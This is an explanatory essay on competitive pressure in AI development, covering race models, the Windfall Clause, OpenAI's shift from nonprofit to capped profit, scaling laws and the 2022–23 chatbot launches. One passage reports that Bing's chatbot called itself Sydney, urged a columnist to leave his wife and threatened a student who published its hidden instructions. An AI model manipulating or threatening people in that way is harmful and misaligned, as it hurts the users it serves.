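If developers race because the winner gains much more than the losers, sharing the winner's gains should slow the race. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposed that AI companies sign a binding pledge to donate much of any extremely large profits. Such a pledge would limit what shareholders could gain from success, as did the cap OpenAI placed on its investors' returns that year. The clause was meant mainly to help people who lost their jobs to AI and to limit inequality, not to make AI safer.

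The suggested rates are marginal, like income tax rates, with brackets set as shares of world output. A company would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on those between 1% and 10%, and 50% on those above 10%. In the paper's example, a company earns $5 trillion in profit in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion, and owes about $488 billion for that year. For a company in 2019 with a 1% chance of reaching that point, the pledge would have an expected cost of about $650 million in present value, roughly 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015.

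Directors could probably sign such a pledge legally, because American courts judge a corporate gift by its expected cost at the time. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the pledge to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when investors had recently valued the company at $100 million. The options eventually brought Zuckerberg more than $5.3 billion, but they were reasonable pay when the company granted them.

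*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) added the pledge to the Armstrong model, with τ as the share of the prize that the winner gives away. It also defined "donation enmity", which measures how much less a company values money given to good causes than money it keeps. At a donation enmity of 0.2, a company values a donated dollar at 80 cents.

If every company pledges half the prize in the earlier case, where e = 0.4 and Δ = 0.1, a successful winner gets 0.5 from the half it keeps and 0.4 from the half it donates, or 0.9 in total. A loser gets 0.3 from the half its rival keeps and 0.4 from the donated half, or 0.7. Relative to the winner's payoff, the gap shrinks from 0.4/1 to 0.2/0.9, so effective enmity falls from 0.4 to 0.222. The leader's safety rises from 0.25 to 0.1/0.222 = 0.45.

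The pledge also raises the leader's expected payoff, from 0.25 to 0.45 × 0.9 = 0.405, because its prize is smaller but much less likely to be destroyed. In this case the leader would do best if everyone pledged about 79%, the lowest share that makes full safety stable.

These calculations use much larger pledges than the original rates would produce. The company that owes $488 billion on profits of $5 trillion gives away just under 10%. With τ at that level, safety in the same example would rise only from 0.25 to about 0.27. A clause strong enough to change behavior would have to take a large share of the profits, and companies would be much less willing to sign it once those profits looked likely.

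Another obstacle is that the pledge in Bova and colleagues' model takes effect only if every competitor signs, so one company could block it by refusing. A company so far ahead that it can already take full safety precautions would lose money by joining. The winner might also break the promise, and a company with very powerful AI might be able to stop a court from enforcing it. O'Keefe and colleagues also worry about creative accounting. They accept that taxing such profits might be better, although a pledge needs the consent of only a few companies and could send money to other countries.

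### When customers, courts and regulators reward care

The Armstrong model has no customers, so a safe AI earns its developer no more than a dangerous one, except by avoiding disaster. A common reply to the race models is that real companies' customers pay partly for safety.

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, describe when companies have a financial incentive to make their products safe. If customers can tell how safe a product is, they will refuse a dangerous one or pay less for it. Liability law and regulation add to the pressure where customers cannot judge safety for themselves. Drug companies, like AI developers, gain from getting to market early, yet they do not generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulators, courts and buyers already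 make drug companies bear much of the cost of their failures.

Askell and colleagues thought that the incentives to make products safe were weaker for AI. Customers can't inspect a neural network, just as airline passengers can't inspect a plane's software, and the developer may not understand the network much better. Waiting to see which products cause accidents doesn't help if the first serious accident is irreversible. The people harmed are also often not the customers. When a court buys software that predicts which defendants will reoffend, for example, a biased prediction hurts the defendant. Askell and colleagues use facial recognition, which Microsoft asked governments to regulate in 2018, to show how a company might not recover the cost of safeguards if nobody could hold it liable for misuse.

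The reply about customers therefore holds mainly for failures that cost the customers themselves money. Competition can weaken even the incentives that do exist. Askell and colleagues describe a collective action problem, in which every company would prefer that all took care but each gains by taking less. Anthropic later used a similar argument in its safety framework. The problem is easier to solve when companies trust each other and when a company loses little by being the only one to take care. Askell and colleagues therefore suggest shared safety research and more outside oversight, which would let companies check on one another.

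### Races that last many rounds

In the Armstrong model, each competitor makes one decision and then the race ends. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models longer races using evolutionary game theory, in which players gradually copy whoever is earning more. At each step, companies choose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development is faster, but a company that always chooses it runs a fixed risk of a setback that wipes out its gains.

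Suppose unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast and a very large prize is close. The outcome depends on the size of the risk:

- Below 33%, unsafe development spreads, and the companies are better off for it on average.
- Between 33% and 78%, the companies would all do better if they all took care, but unsafe development still spreads.
- Above 78%, companies take care without being made to.

The lower threshold is a one-in-three risk of a setback. Two unsafe companies collect the prize 1.5 times as fast as two safe ones but keep it only if they avoid a setback, so above that threshold the extra speed no longer makes up for the expected loss.

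Han and colleagues conclude that regulation is useful only in the middle range and does harm below it. Their conclusion is based only on the payoffs of the companies in the race, not harm to anyone else. If the prize is far off, steady income matters more than winning, and careful companies generally do better.

Until recently, researchers had little direct evidence on whether people behave as these models predict. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online and paired them as rival technology companies. In each round, players chose either Safe, which moved them one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and usually earned them more immediately. After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player in front at the end won a prize worth £2.

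A winner who had played Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A winner in the 60% group who had played Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of a setback.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered the prediction that people facing a 90% maximum would be more careful than those facing 60%. In the main analysis of 338 participants, however, both groups played Unsafe about 56% of the time. A separate test of people's willingness to gamble did not predict their choices either. The researchers later added the 10% group, which played Unsafe 64% of the time.

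This result counts against the simpler theory. In the researchers' reduced version of the game, the stable strategy is to start with an unsafe move at 60% and a safe move at 90%, so behavior should have changed sharply between the two. They made their model fit the data by allowing for a lot of random behavior.

They then looked for patterns they had not predicted. The clearest was that people tended to play Unsafe after their rival had done so. In one analysis, a rival's unsafe move more than doubled the odds of an unsafe reply. In another, which allowed for some pairs being consistently more reckless than others, the effect was smaller and narrowly missed statistical significance. The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players chose Safe, those further behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this was significant only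 when the analysis also accounted for each player's first move.

Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show that having one made anyone less careful. Players also risked only their own winnings, whereas the main worry about AI companies is harm to other people. The results suggest that developers may respond more to what a competitor has just done than to estimates of risk, but playing an online game for £2 is very different from deciding, as a company board, whether to delay a product.

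### How well the assumptions fit AI companies

The idea of a single prize comes from the belief that the first AGI would let its owner dominate everyone else. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that a narrow lead would be enough. A developer at level 30 on some capability scale might dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29, and rivals can catch up by imitating a leading model's outputs or stealing the model. By 2026 several companies were selling competing models, and coming second was clearly worth a lot.

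A smaller difference between first and second place lowers e, which makes the race safer. But easy imitation also keeps the competitors close together, which lowers Δ. In the worked example, halving both e and Δ would leave safety at 0.25.

The race also has no obvious end, and Askell and colleagues think it may be a permanent contest to stay ahead, as in many technology industries. Companies in such a contest have reputations to protect, and a company that is behind can benefit from the leader's research and from clearer rules. A secure leader has less reason to trade safety for speed. But a permanent contest also gives companies many chances to copy each other's shortcuts, as the players in the experiment seemed to do.

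The score c − s treats every precaution as lost speed. A commenter on *AI arms race*, an online discussion of the model, objected that developers need some safety for their systems to work in the real world at all. This is true of research that makes a model follow instructions better, which also improves the product. The formula fits much better when a developer holds back a finished model for another month of tests, which the model does not need in order to work.

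Armstrong and colleagues also assume that a disaster ruins every team equally. Bova and colleagues note that this could happen without human extinction, for example if governments responded to the disaster by banning the technology. Most accidents would be smaller. If the careless company bears most of the loss, it has more reason to prevent an accident than its rivals have to fear one. If people outside the companies bear most of it, the company may be less careful than the model predicts.

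### Whether talk of a race helps to cause one

Some critics think that describing AI development as a race is itself dangerous. Partly for this reason, Bova and colleagues mostly write "competition" instead. Askell and colleagues treat companies as purely profit-seeking to study a bad case, but they similarly warn that expecting companies to behave this way may encourage them to do so.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum apply the objection mainly to governments. They set out the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if neither had raced. In their illustration, each side gets 3 if neither races. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 1, which includes an allowance for the risk of catastrophe.

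Their solution is that the two choices are not independent, because one country's decision to race makes its rival more likely to race too. If racing made the rival certain to follow, it would have a payoff of 1. Holding back would have an expected payoff of 3 times the probability that the rival also held back, so it would be the better choice if that probability were above one in three. The numbers are illustrative, and the argument does not depend on their exact values.

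Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think there is a real danger that American efforts to win an AI race with China could provoke one. Many American politicians and executives say that a race is already under way, but the three researchers think China does not yet appear determined to race to build AI far beyond human ability.

Talk probably matters less between companies, because they can try each other's products instead of guessing at a secret program, but it can still be useful to them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that OpenAI has argued against rules on the use of copyrighted material by saying the rules would hurt America's chances against China. Such rules would also have cost OpenAI money.

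## 2015 to 2021: OpenAI's nonprofit promise and the cost of compute

OpenAI's founders wanted a laboratory with no financial reason to race. *Introducing OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2015), the founding statement of December 2015, described a nonprofit that would work "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It would encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. The co-chairs were Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who ran the startup investor Y Combinator at the time. They and other backers, including Peter Thiel, had committed $1 billion, of which OpenAI expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" in the next few years.

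The founders considered competition from the start. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first", according to the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. In November Altman proposed requiring the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might endanger humanity, and mentioning this requirement in researchers' contracts.

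Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's first chief technology officer, had originally aimed to raise $100 million. Musk told them to announce a far bigger number to avoid "sounding hopeless", and offered to cover whatever others did not give. OpenAI (2024) reported in *OpenAI and Elon Musk* that the nonprofit had received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. The total of roughly $135 million exceeded the original target but was about 13% of the announced $1 billion.

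### Why the founders decided they needed billions

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing it of abandoning its mission, and OpenAI responded by publishing emails from its early years. OpenAI chose emails that helped its case, but the founders wrote them long before the lawsuit, and the emails show a clear change in their thinking about compute.

In February 2016 the research director, Ilya Sutskever, one of the two students in Hinton's 2012 auction, told Musk that top people, who produced powerful ideas, mattered more than large clusters of computers. Such people were already expensive, and OpenAI paid Sutskever more than $1.9 million that year, according to *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands* (Kahn, 2019). By June 2017 Sutskever thought that 95% of progress came from running big experiments quickly. OpenAI's program for playing the video game Dota 2 kept improving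 as the team added computers. Sutskever explained that a university laboratory could once keep up with Google because researchers were unable to combine many machines in one experiment. Now that researchers could do so, the smallest cluster that could compete was 10 to 100 times larger.

A month later Sutskever estimated the cost of this in an email that OpenAI (2024) reproduced in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. OpenAI had 600 graphics processors, the chips that train neural networks, and wanted 5,000. They would cost up to $12 million to buy and $5–6 million to run for the next year. Sutskever estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's AI laboratories, had about 100,000. Donors could have paid for 5,000 chips, but Sutskever expected spending to grow exponentially. He thought the hardware for AGI would cost less than $10 billion, which is 400 times what Goertzel had asked for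 in 2010.

That summer Musk, Brockman and Sutskever agreed that OpenAI needed a for-profit company, but they could not agree on who would control it. According to OpenAI, Musk demanded a majority of the shares, initial control of the board and the job of chief executive. On September 20, 2017, Brockman and Sutskever told Musk that these terms could leave him with sole control of AGI. They also admitted that they had let "the idea of financial return 2–3 years down the line" drive their decisions, and that they had not objected to Musk's control earlier because they thought their own shares were good enough.

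This is unusually direct evidence that money affected a decision about who would control AGI, because the two men admitted it privately, unprompted and against their own interest. It also shows that they could change course even when doing so lost OpenAI funding. Musk replied within minutes that he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying, and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, had to cover salaries and running costs.

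In January 2018 Brockman reported that people OpenAI had approached were interested in donating and had a "very large appetite" for investing. He wanted OpenAI to try its best to remain a nonprofit, but it was losing recruits almost entirely over pay. Musk proposed a merger with Tesla, and when the others declined, he left the board in February. In December he wrote that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it."

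*Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (OpenAI, 2025), a letter to California's attorney general, says that OpenAI had needed to pay competitive salaries "to survive and fulfill its mission". However, OpenAI was in no danger of closing at the time. Nine days before Musk's message, Altman had told him that it had enough money for about two years, even if it grew aggressively. But it could not afford to keep up with Google, and its leaders believed that a laboratory that fell behind would have little influence over AGI.

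### The promise to stop competing

OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018, two months after Musk left. There, it wrote that its primary duty was to humanity and that it feared the late stages of AGI development could become a race "without time for adequate safety precautions". If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI promised to stop competing with it and start assisting it. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

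The Armstrong model shows why such a promise could help. In the earlier example, the leader cut its safety level to 0.25 just to stay ahead of the second team. If the second team had credibly promised to drop out, the leader could have taken full precautions, and both teams would have been better off.

The promise was hard to make credible. OpenAI would judge for itself whether a rival shared its values and how close that rival was to AGI. It would make that judgment when it had the most to lose, after years of raising money from people who expected it to win. OpenAI also wrote in the Charter that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because advocacy alone would not be enough, and staying there required ever more capital. OpenAI gave up nothing by making the promise in 2018, much as Google gave up nothing by promising DeepMind an ethics board four years earlier. In *Planning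 for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI still cited the promise as a way of aligning its incentives, but it left the promise out of a new set of principles in April 2026, according to Index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*.

### Returns capped at 100 times

In March 2019 OpenAI moved most of its staff into a new company, OpenAI LP, which employed about 100 people. Announcing it in *OpenAI LP*, OpenAI (2019) wrote that it would need to invest billions of dollars in compute and people, and that no existing legal structure suited it. It called its solution a "capped-profit" company:

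- The nonprofit's board controlled the company.
- Investors and employees signed agreements that the Charter came first, even if they lost their whole stake as a result.
- Only a minority of board members could hold stakes, and those members could not vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.
- Investors in the first round could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and anything above that went to the nonprofit.

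TechCrunch calculated at the time that an investor who put in $10 million would reach the cap at $1 billion. If that stake generated $3 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would get the other $2 billion. If it generated $300 million, the investor would keep all of it.

A cap this high would rarely matter to an ordinary startup. DeepMind's early investors made about 50 times their money, so the cap would not have reduced their return. Irpan's *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing* (2020) likewise compared a 100-fold return with what people make by investing early in a very successful company. OpenAI responded that AGI would be worth many times the cap, so most of its value would still go to the nonprofit. The cap limited what investors could gain from AGI, but left them with nearly the usual reasons to want a profitable business before AGI arrived.

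Later investors negotiated their own caps. In 2021, Altman described the multiple as "single digits now", according to *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*. A cap that low would limit investors' gains even from an ordinary commercial success. The nonprofit also received a capped stake in exchange for the assets it transferred. Altman told Musk in a 2022 text message that the arrangement let the board cancel all equity if safety required it. In May 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced a plan to remove the cap and give everyone ordinary stock.

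When OpenAI set up the company, it wrote that it was working on new technology, "not commercial products". It hoped to work out how to earn a return only after creating safe AGI.

### Microsoft's first billion

OpenAI began to revise that plan four months later. In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion, more than seven times what donors had given. Brockman wrote in the announcement (OpenAI, 2019) that building a product was the most obvious way to pay for compute but would change the company's focus. OpenAI would instead license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them.

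Microsoft also became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, so part of its $1 billion investment could come back as payment for computing. Microsoft (2019) expected the work to improve Azure, its cloud business, for other customers. Brockman told Kahn that Microsoft owned a "significant but not majority" stake. Microsoft did not invest in the first round, which had the 100-fold cap, and OpenAI would not disclose Microsoft's cap.

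Microsoft's commercial rights did not extend to AGI. Brockman told Kahn that OpenAI could also refuse to license an earlier technology if licensing it would conflict with its mission. DeepMind's founders had made a similar bargain in 2014, when they gave their buyer what they could build soon and tried to keep special control over AGI. But because AGI was excluded, Microsoft could earn a return from licensing only if OpenAI kept producing technology worth selling before then. OpenAI now depended on one company for its largest expense.

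### Scaling laws as a case for investment

Six months after the Microsoft deal, OpenAI researchers published measurements of what extra compute bought. They studied loss, which measures how badly a language model predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of many sizes and found that loss followed a simple formula when they divided compute well between model size and data:

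L = (C₀ / C)^0.05

L is the loss, C is the compute and C₀ is a constant. Ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11%, because it multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89. Halving the loss takes about a million (2^20) times the compute. Under the same formulas, a developer with ten times the compute should make its model about 5.4 times larger and use 1.9 times as much data. The details of a model's design affected the loss much less than its scale did.

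An improvement of 11% for ten times the money may look like a bad bargain. But it was predictable, with some of the trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. Goertzel's potential backers in 2010 had no way to tell what $25 million would buy, whereas a developer could now estimate the result of a training run before paying for it. Suppose a first run costs $5 million and the price of compute stays the same:

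| Cost of training run | Loss compared with the first run |
|---|---|
| $5 million | 100% |
| $50 million | 89% |
| $500 million | 79% |
| $5 billion | 71% |

A developer that believed lower loss would bring valuable abilities had a reason to keep paying for larger runs, and it would fall behind if it could not raise ten times as much money for the next one. The formula did not predict how much customers would pay for a lower loss, or which abilities would come with it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, stressed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that nobody could have known in advance what models would be able to do at a particular loss. A developer could therefore plan its spending years ahead without knowing which dangers it would have to test for.

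OpenAI told the attorney general that GPT-3, the language model it finished in 2020, took over 17,000 times as much compute as GPT-1 had two years earlier. By the formula, that increase alone would cut loss by about 39%. OpenAI also wrote that GPT-3 cost billions of dollars to develop, which looks far too high. Outside estimates put the training run at roughly $5 million to $12 million, and OpenAI had raised little more than $1 billion in total.

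The exact figures from 2020 are out of date, since DeepMind researchers found in 2022 that developers should spend a larger share of extra compute on data than those figures implied. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that the loss of OpenAI's models on the company's own code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. Since February 2026 it has fallen by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. Steady growth in compute cannot explain the jump, because under the 2020 formula it would lower loss at a steady percentage rate. OpenAI attributes the jump mainly to long-term investment in research and compute and only partly to automation, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs*.

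### GPT-2 and GPT-3

OpenAI announced GPT-2, which could write several coherent paragraphs, in February 2019. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. OpenAI at first released only a version with 124 million parameters, because it feared people would use the full model for fake news, impersonation and spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse. By then, two recent Brown University graduates had built their own copy with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

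Some researchers accused OpenAI of withholding GPT-2 for publicity, and OpenAI announced that decision less than a month before it announced its capped-profit company. The attention may have helped with fundraising, but sales cannot explain the decision, since OpenAI had no product and released the model for free after nine months. OpenAI also lost very little by waiting. Its handling of GPT-2 is therefore weak evidence of what it would do with a model it could sell.

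In 2020 OpenAI introduced GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI trained it on computers that Microsoft provided. In June OpenAI began offering access through an API, an interface that let approved developers send text to the model on OpenAI's machines. The API was OpenAI's first commercial product. In March 2019 the company had said it was not working on any. In September 2020 Microsoft got an exclusive license to GPT-3 itself, while other customers could use the model only through the API.

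OpenAI gave three reasons for not publishing GPT-3. Selling access would help pay for research, including safety research. The model was so large that few organizations could run it themselves, so an interface would help smaller businesses use it. OpenAI could also cut off people who misused the model.

OpenAI's safety reason for keeping GPT-3's parameters private had substance. The company reviewed applications before they went live and kept a waiting list until November 2021, which probably cost it some sales. In 2021 it found that some players of AI Dungeon, a text game built on GPT-3, were generating sexual stories about children, and it told the game's developer to act. The developer added a filter, which OpenAI could not have forced on someone running a private copy. But safety does not explain why OpenAI gave Microsoft an exclusive license. OpenAI had eventually released the full GPT-2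 model, but it kept GPT-3's parameters private even after other developers made models of similar size available for download in 2022.

Revenue explains those choices better. If OpenAI had published GPT-3, any cloud company could have sold access to it without paying OpenAI, and an exclusive license would have been worth little. The need for money also explains why OpenAI so quickly gave up its plan to avoid products.

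OpenAI's leaders wanted control over its technology more than a year before they concluded that they needed billions of dollars. In January 2016, Sutskever wrote to Musk that it would make sense to be "less open" as OpenAI got closer to building AI, and Musk agreed. In its Charter, OpenAI also predicted that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less. It would probably have stopped publishing its best models eventually even with unlimited donations. But the cost of compute better explains why it did so as early as 2020, and why it sold access instead of holding the model back or sharing it with selected researchers.

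### The departures that led to Anthropic

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, left at the end of 2020. Several colleagues left around the same time, including his sister Daniela Amodei, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish. In 2021 they founded Anthropic as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must also weigh a stated public purpose.

OpenAI described the split as friendly. In December 2020 it wrote that Amodei and a handful of colleagues were planning a project that would probably focus less on products and more on research, and that it supported the move. But the Financial Times reported in May 2021 that the two sides had disagreed about OpenAI's direction after the Microsoft investment.

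In a 2024 interview, Amodei said it was false that the group had left OpenAI because of the Microsoft deal, and pointed out that he had helped to commercialize GPT-3 himself. By his account, the founders believed that more compute would keep making models better and that this made safety work essential. He said they did not trust OpenAI's leaders to handle both scaling and safety well, and thought it more productive to pursue their own vision than to argue with someone else's.

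Both companies had an interest in how people understood the split. OpenAI would not have wanted to admit that senior researchers distrusted its leaders on safety, while Anthropic recruits staff and customers partly on its reputation for caution. Amodei's denial that he left in protest at commercialization is fairly credible, because that explanation would have been more flattering. His denial does not rule out money as a cause, since a disagreement over how to commercialize a model safely is partly about how much revenue to give up.

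The founders still needed capital after leaving OpenAI. At least five of the ten researchers behind the scaling laws joined Anthropic, including Kaplan, who is now its chief science officer. In May 2021 the company announced its first funding round, led by Jaan Tallinn, who had also invested in DeepMind. It raised $124 million, almost as much as OpenAI had ever received in donations. But at 2020 prices, a single training run with ten times GPT-3's compute would have cost between $50 million and $120 million.

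## 2022 and 2023: ChatGPT creates a consumer market

Google and Anthropic both had working chatbots before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but neither had offered one to the general public. Google announced Meena in 2020 and later built LaMDA, and Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022. Both companies could wait with little risk of losing customers, because no rival had a popular product.

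### Why Google and Anthropic held back

Google considered its Meena chatbot too risky to release, according to Communications Today's *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, a reprint of a New York Times article from April 2023. In December 2022, Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, told staff that wrong answers posed more "reputational risk" to Google than to a small startup, according to a CNBC story quoted in Slashdot's *Google Execs Warn Company's Reputation Could Suffer If It Moves Too Fast*.

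Google also had a financial reason to wait. Ads brought in more than 80% of its revenue, and people who get a full answer from a chatbot have less reason to click on them, as Grant and Metz explained in the New York Times that month. Since waiting was both the cautious and the profitable choice, Google's restraint is weak evidence that it would give up money for safety. Its treatment of critical research also suggests that it cared a lot about its image. In 2020 it stopped two ethics researchers, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, from publishing a paper that warned that language models could produce abusive and discriminatory text. In 2022 it refused to let another researcher publish a paper on the security and privacy risks of the largest models.

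Anthropic had about 50 employees and no older business to protect. It wrote in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that it had chosen to use Claude for safety research instead of releasing it, and that it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. Amodei has since said that he feared a release would start an arms race. According to NDTV, in 2026 he called the delay "very commercially expensive" and said that Anthropic had probably lost the lead in consumer AI because of it, although the world had probably gained a few months. Perrigo's 2024 TIME profile, *Inside Anthropic*, puts the delay's likely cost in the billions of dollars.

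Amodei could not have known this in the summer of 2022, when even OpenAI did not expect a chatbot to be so popular. Anthropic had also recently received $500 million from FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, so it did not urgently need sales. The delay is good evidence that Anthropic's leaders took the danger of a race seriously, but much weaker evidence that they would have knowingly given up billions of dollars to avoid one.

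Anthropic's decision not to sell its chatbot may even have hastened the race. OpenAI had considered launching a chat assistant in March 2023 with its next model, GPT-4. In mid-November 2022 Altman heard rumors of Anthropic's chatbot and told staff to get one ready as fast as possible, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI* (2026), which cites four people familiar with the matter. OpenAI hurried to release its assistant before Anthropic's, and launched ChatGPT two weeks later.

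### Ten weeks from ChatGPT to Bing

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, as a free "research preview". According to an Atlantic article quoted in Willison (2023), the launch was so quiet that many employees did not notice it, including some who worked on safety. Some staff bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. ChatGPT had a million users within five days. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it reached 100 million monthly users in January 2023.

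By December 21, Google's managers had declared a "code red". They moved staff from several departments, including trust and safety, to help develop and release AI products. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, returned for meetings about how to respond to an apparent threat to its $149 billion search business, according to a New York Times story quoted in Slashdot's *Google Calls In Help From Larry Page and Sergey Brin*. Losing 1% of that business would have cost Google about $1.5 billion a year. Google had kept its chatbots private partly to protect search, but it now needed to release one to protect that business.

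In January 2023 the New York Times described an internal presentation in which Google planned to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept when releasing AI. A fast-track process called the Green Lane would push the staff who checked products for fairness and ethics to approve them sooner. Altman replied on Twitter that "recalibrate" obviously meant "increase", and promised that OpenAI would accept less risk as its models became more powerful.

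Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on February 6, 2023. The next day Microsoft launched a version of its Bing search engine that included a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology. Microsoft told investors that each percentage point of the search advertising market was worth $2 billion a year in revenue. Bing was a distant second to Google, so Microsoft had much more to gain than to lose from disrupting search. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told The Verge he wanted people to know that "we made them [Google] dance".

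Bing's chatbot began to misbehave within days, especially in long conversations. It called itself Sydney, an internal code name. It sent Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, messages declaring love for him and urging him to leave his wife, and it sent threats to a student who had published its hidden instructions. On February 17 Microsoft limited users to five questions per conversation, and four days later it began to relax the limit.

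Microsoft did not become more cautious after the episode. In mid-March it laid off what remained of an ethics team that had raised concerns about the chatbot, although it said that hundreds of other employees still worked on AI ethics. That month Sam Schillace, a Microsoft executive, wrote to colleagues that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry about "things that can be fixed later". He argued that the first company to introduce a product wins in the long run, and that a few weeks can decide the winner.

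Schillace was partly right about Bing, because Microsoft fixed the worst of the chatbot's behavior with a simple limit after release. Fixing problems after release would not work for irreversible harm. His claim about being first did not hold for search, where Bing's worldwide share was still only about 3% a year later.

### What the $100 billion fall measured

On February 8, the day after the Bing launch, Reuters pointed out a mistake in an advertisement for Google's chatbot, Bard. Bard's answer in the ad credited the James Webb Space Telescope with taking the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, but another telescope had done so in 2004. Shares in Google's parent, Alphabet, fell by as much as 9% that day, and the company lost about $100 billion in market value, according to the Reuters report in TechCentral.

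Some investors probably sold Alphabet shares because Google looked slow, although people often attribute the fall to a hasty release. Gil Luria, an analyst quoted in the report, blamed the mistake on Google's rush to catch up. But Google also held a disappointing event that day, at which it did not explain how or when it would add Bard to its search engine. Microsoft had just launched a chatbot in Bing, and its shares rose by about 3% during the day.

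If investors valued Google's search business at $1 trillion, and the day's news made them think Google was 10 percentage points more likely to lose it, that alone would explain a $100 billion fall. A false statement about a telescope could not plausibly have cost Google nearly that much in damages or lost sales. The mistake probably mattered mainly because investors took it as a sign that Google was behind, although nobody can separate its effect from that of the event.

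The fall also provides little evidence about dangerous releases, because Google had not yet released Bard to the public and the mistake was embarrassing but harmless. By mid-May the shares were worth more than before the fall. Google's managers could have concluded that they needed to test more carefully or move faster. They did some of both, inviting outside testers the week of the fall and opening Bard to some of the public on March 21.

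Google's internal discussions are better evidence of the effect of competition. After ChatGPT's release, Google's top lawyer, Kent Walker, told a council of senior executives who reviewed new technology that the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, was pushing hard to release AI. Jen Gennai, who ran the group that assessed risks, described the message to her staff as "This is the company priority". In March 2023, two of her reviewers recommended blocking Bard. Gennai removed the recommendation from their document and played down the risks, according to two people who spoke to the New York Times. She said reviewers were not supposed to recommend for or against an experimental release, and that she had added risks to the document.

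Google chose not to release Meena when the company had no serious competitor, but it released Bard against its reviewers' advice less than four months after ChatGPT appeared. Bard had better safeguards and a limited launch, so it may not have been riskier than Meena. Even so, Google had become more willing to release a chatbot that its staff thought was not ready.

### Billions for OpenAI and Anthropic

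Microsoft announced a new investment in OpenAI on January 23, 2023. *It's raining money for ChatGPT company OpenAI* (Bass, 2023) put it at $10 billion, ten times what Microsoft had invested in 2019. Talks earlier that month had valued OpenAI at $29 billion, according to *Microsoft eyes $10 billion bet on ChatGPT* (Semafor, 2023). Under the reported terms, Microsoft would receive 75% of OpenAI's profits until it had recovered its investment, and would then have a 49% stake (Fortune, 2023). OpenAI would therefore have to make about $13.3 billion in profit to pay back $10 billion.

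Anthropic also needed new backers, because its investor FTX had gone bankrupt in November 2022. Google invested about $300 million, according to press reports in February 2023. In September, Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion, and in October Google agreed to invest up to $2 billion more. The two later deals were together worth up to 48 times Anthropic's first funding round in 2021. Amazon and Google also sold Anthropic computing power, as Microsoft did to OpenAI, so they stood to gain from its growth as both investors and suppliers.

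TechCrunch obtained a presentation that Anthropic had prepared for investors in early 2023. Anthropic hoped to raise up to $5 billion over two years, according to Slashdot's *Inside Google-Backed Anthropic's $5 Billion, 4-Year Plan To Take on OpenAI*. It planned to spend $1 billion over 18 months on a model ten times as capable as the most powerful AI of the time. It also predicted that the companies that trained the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up" (quoted in AIwire, 2023).

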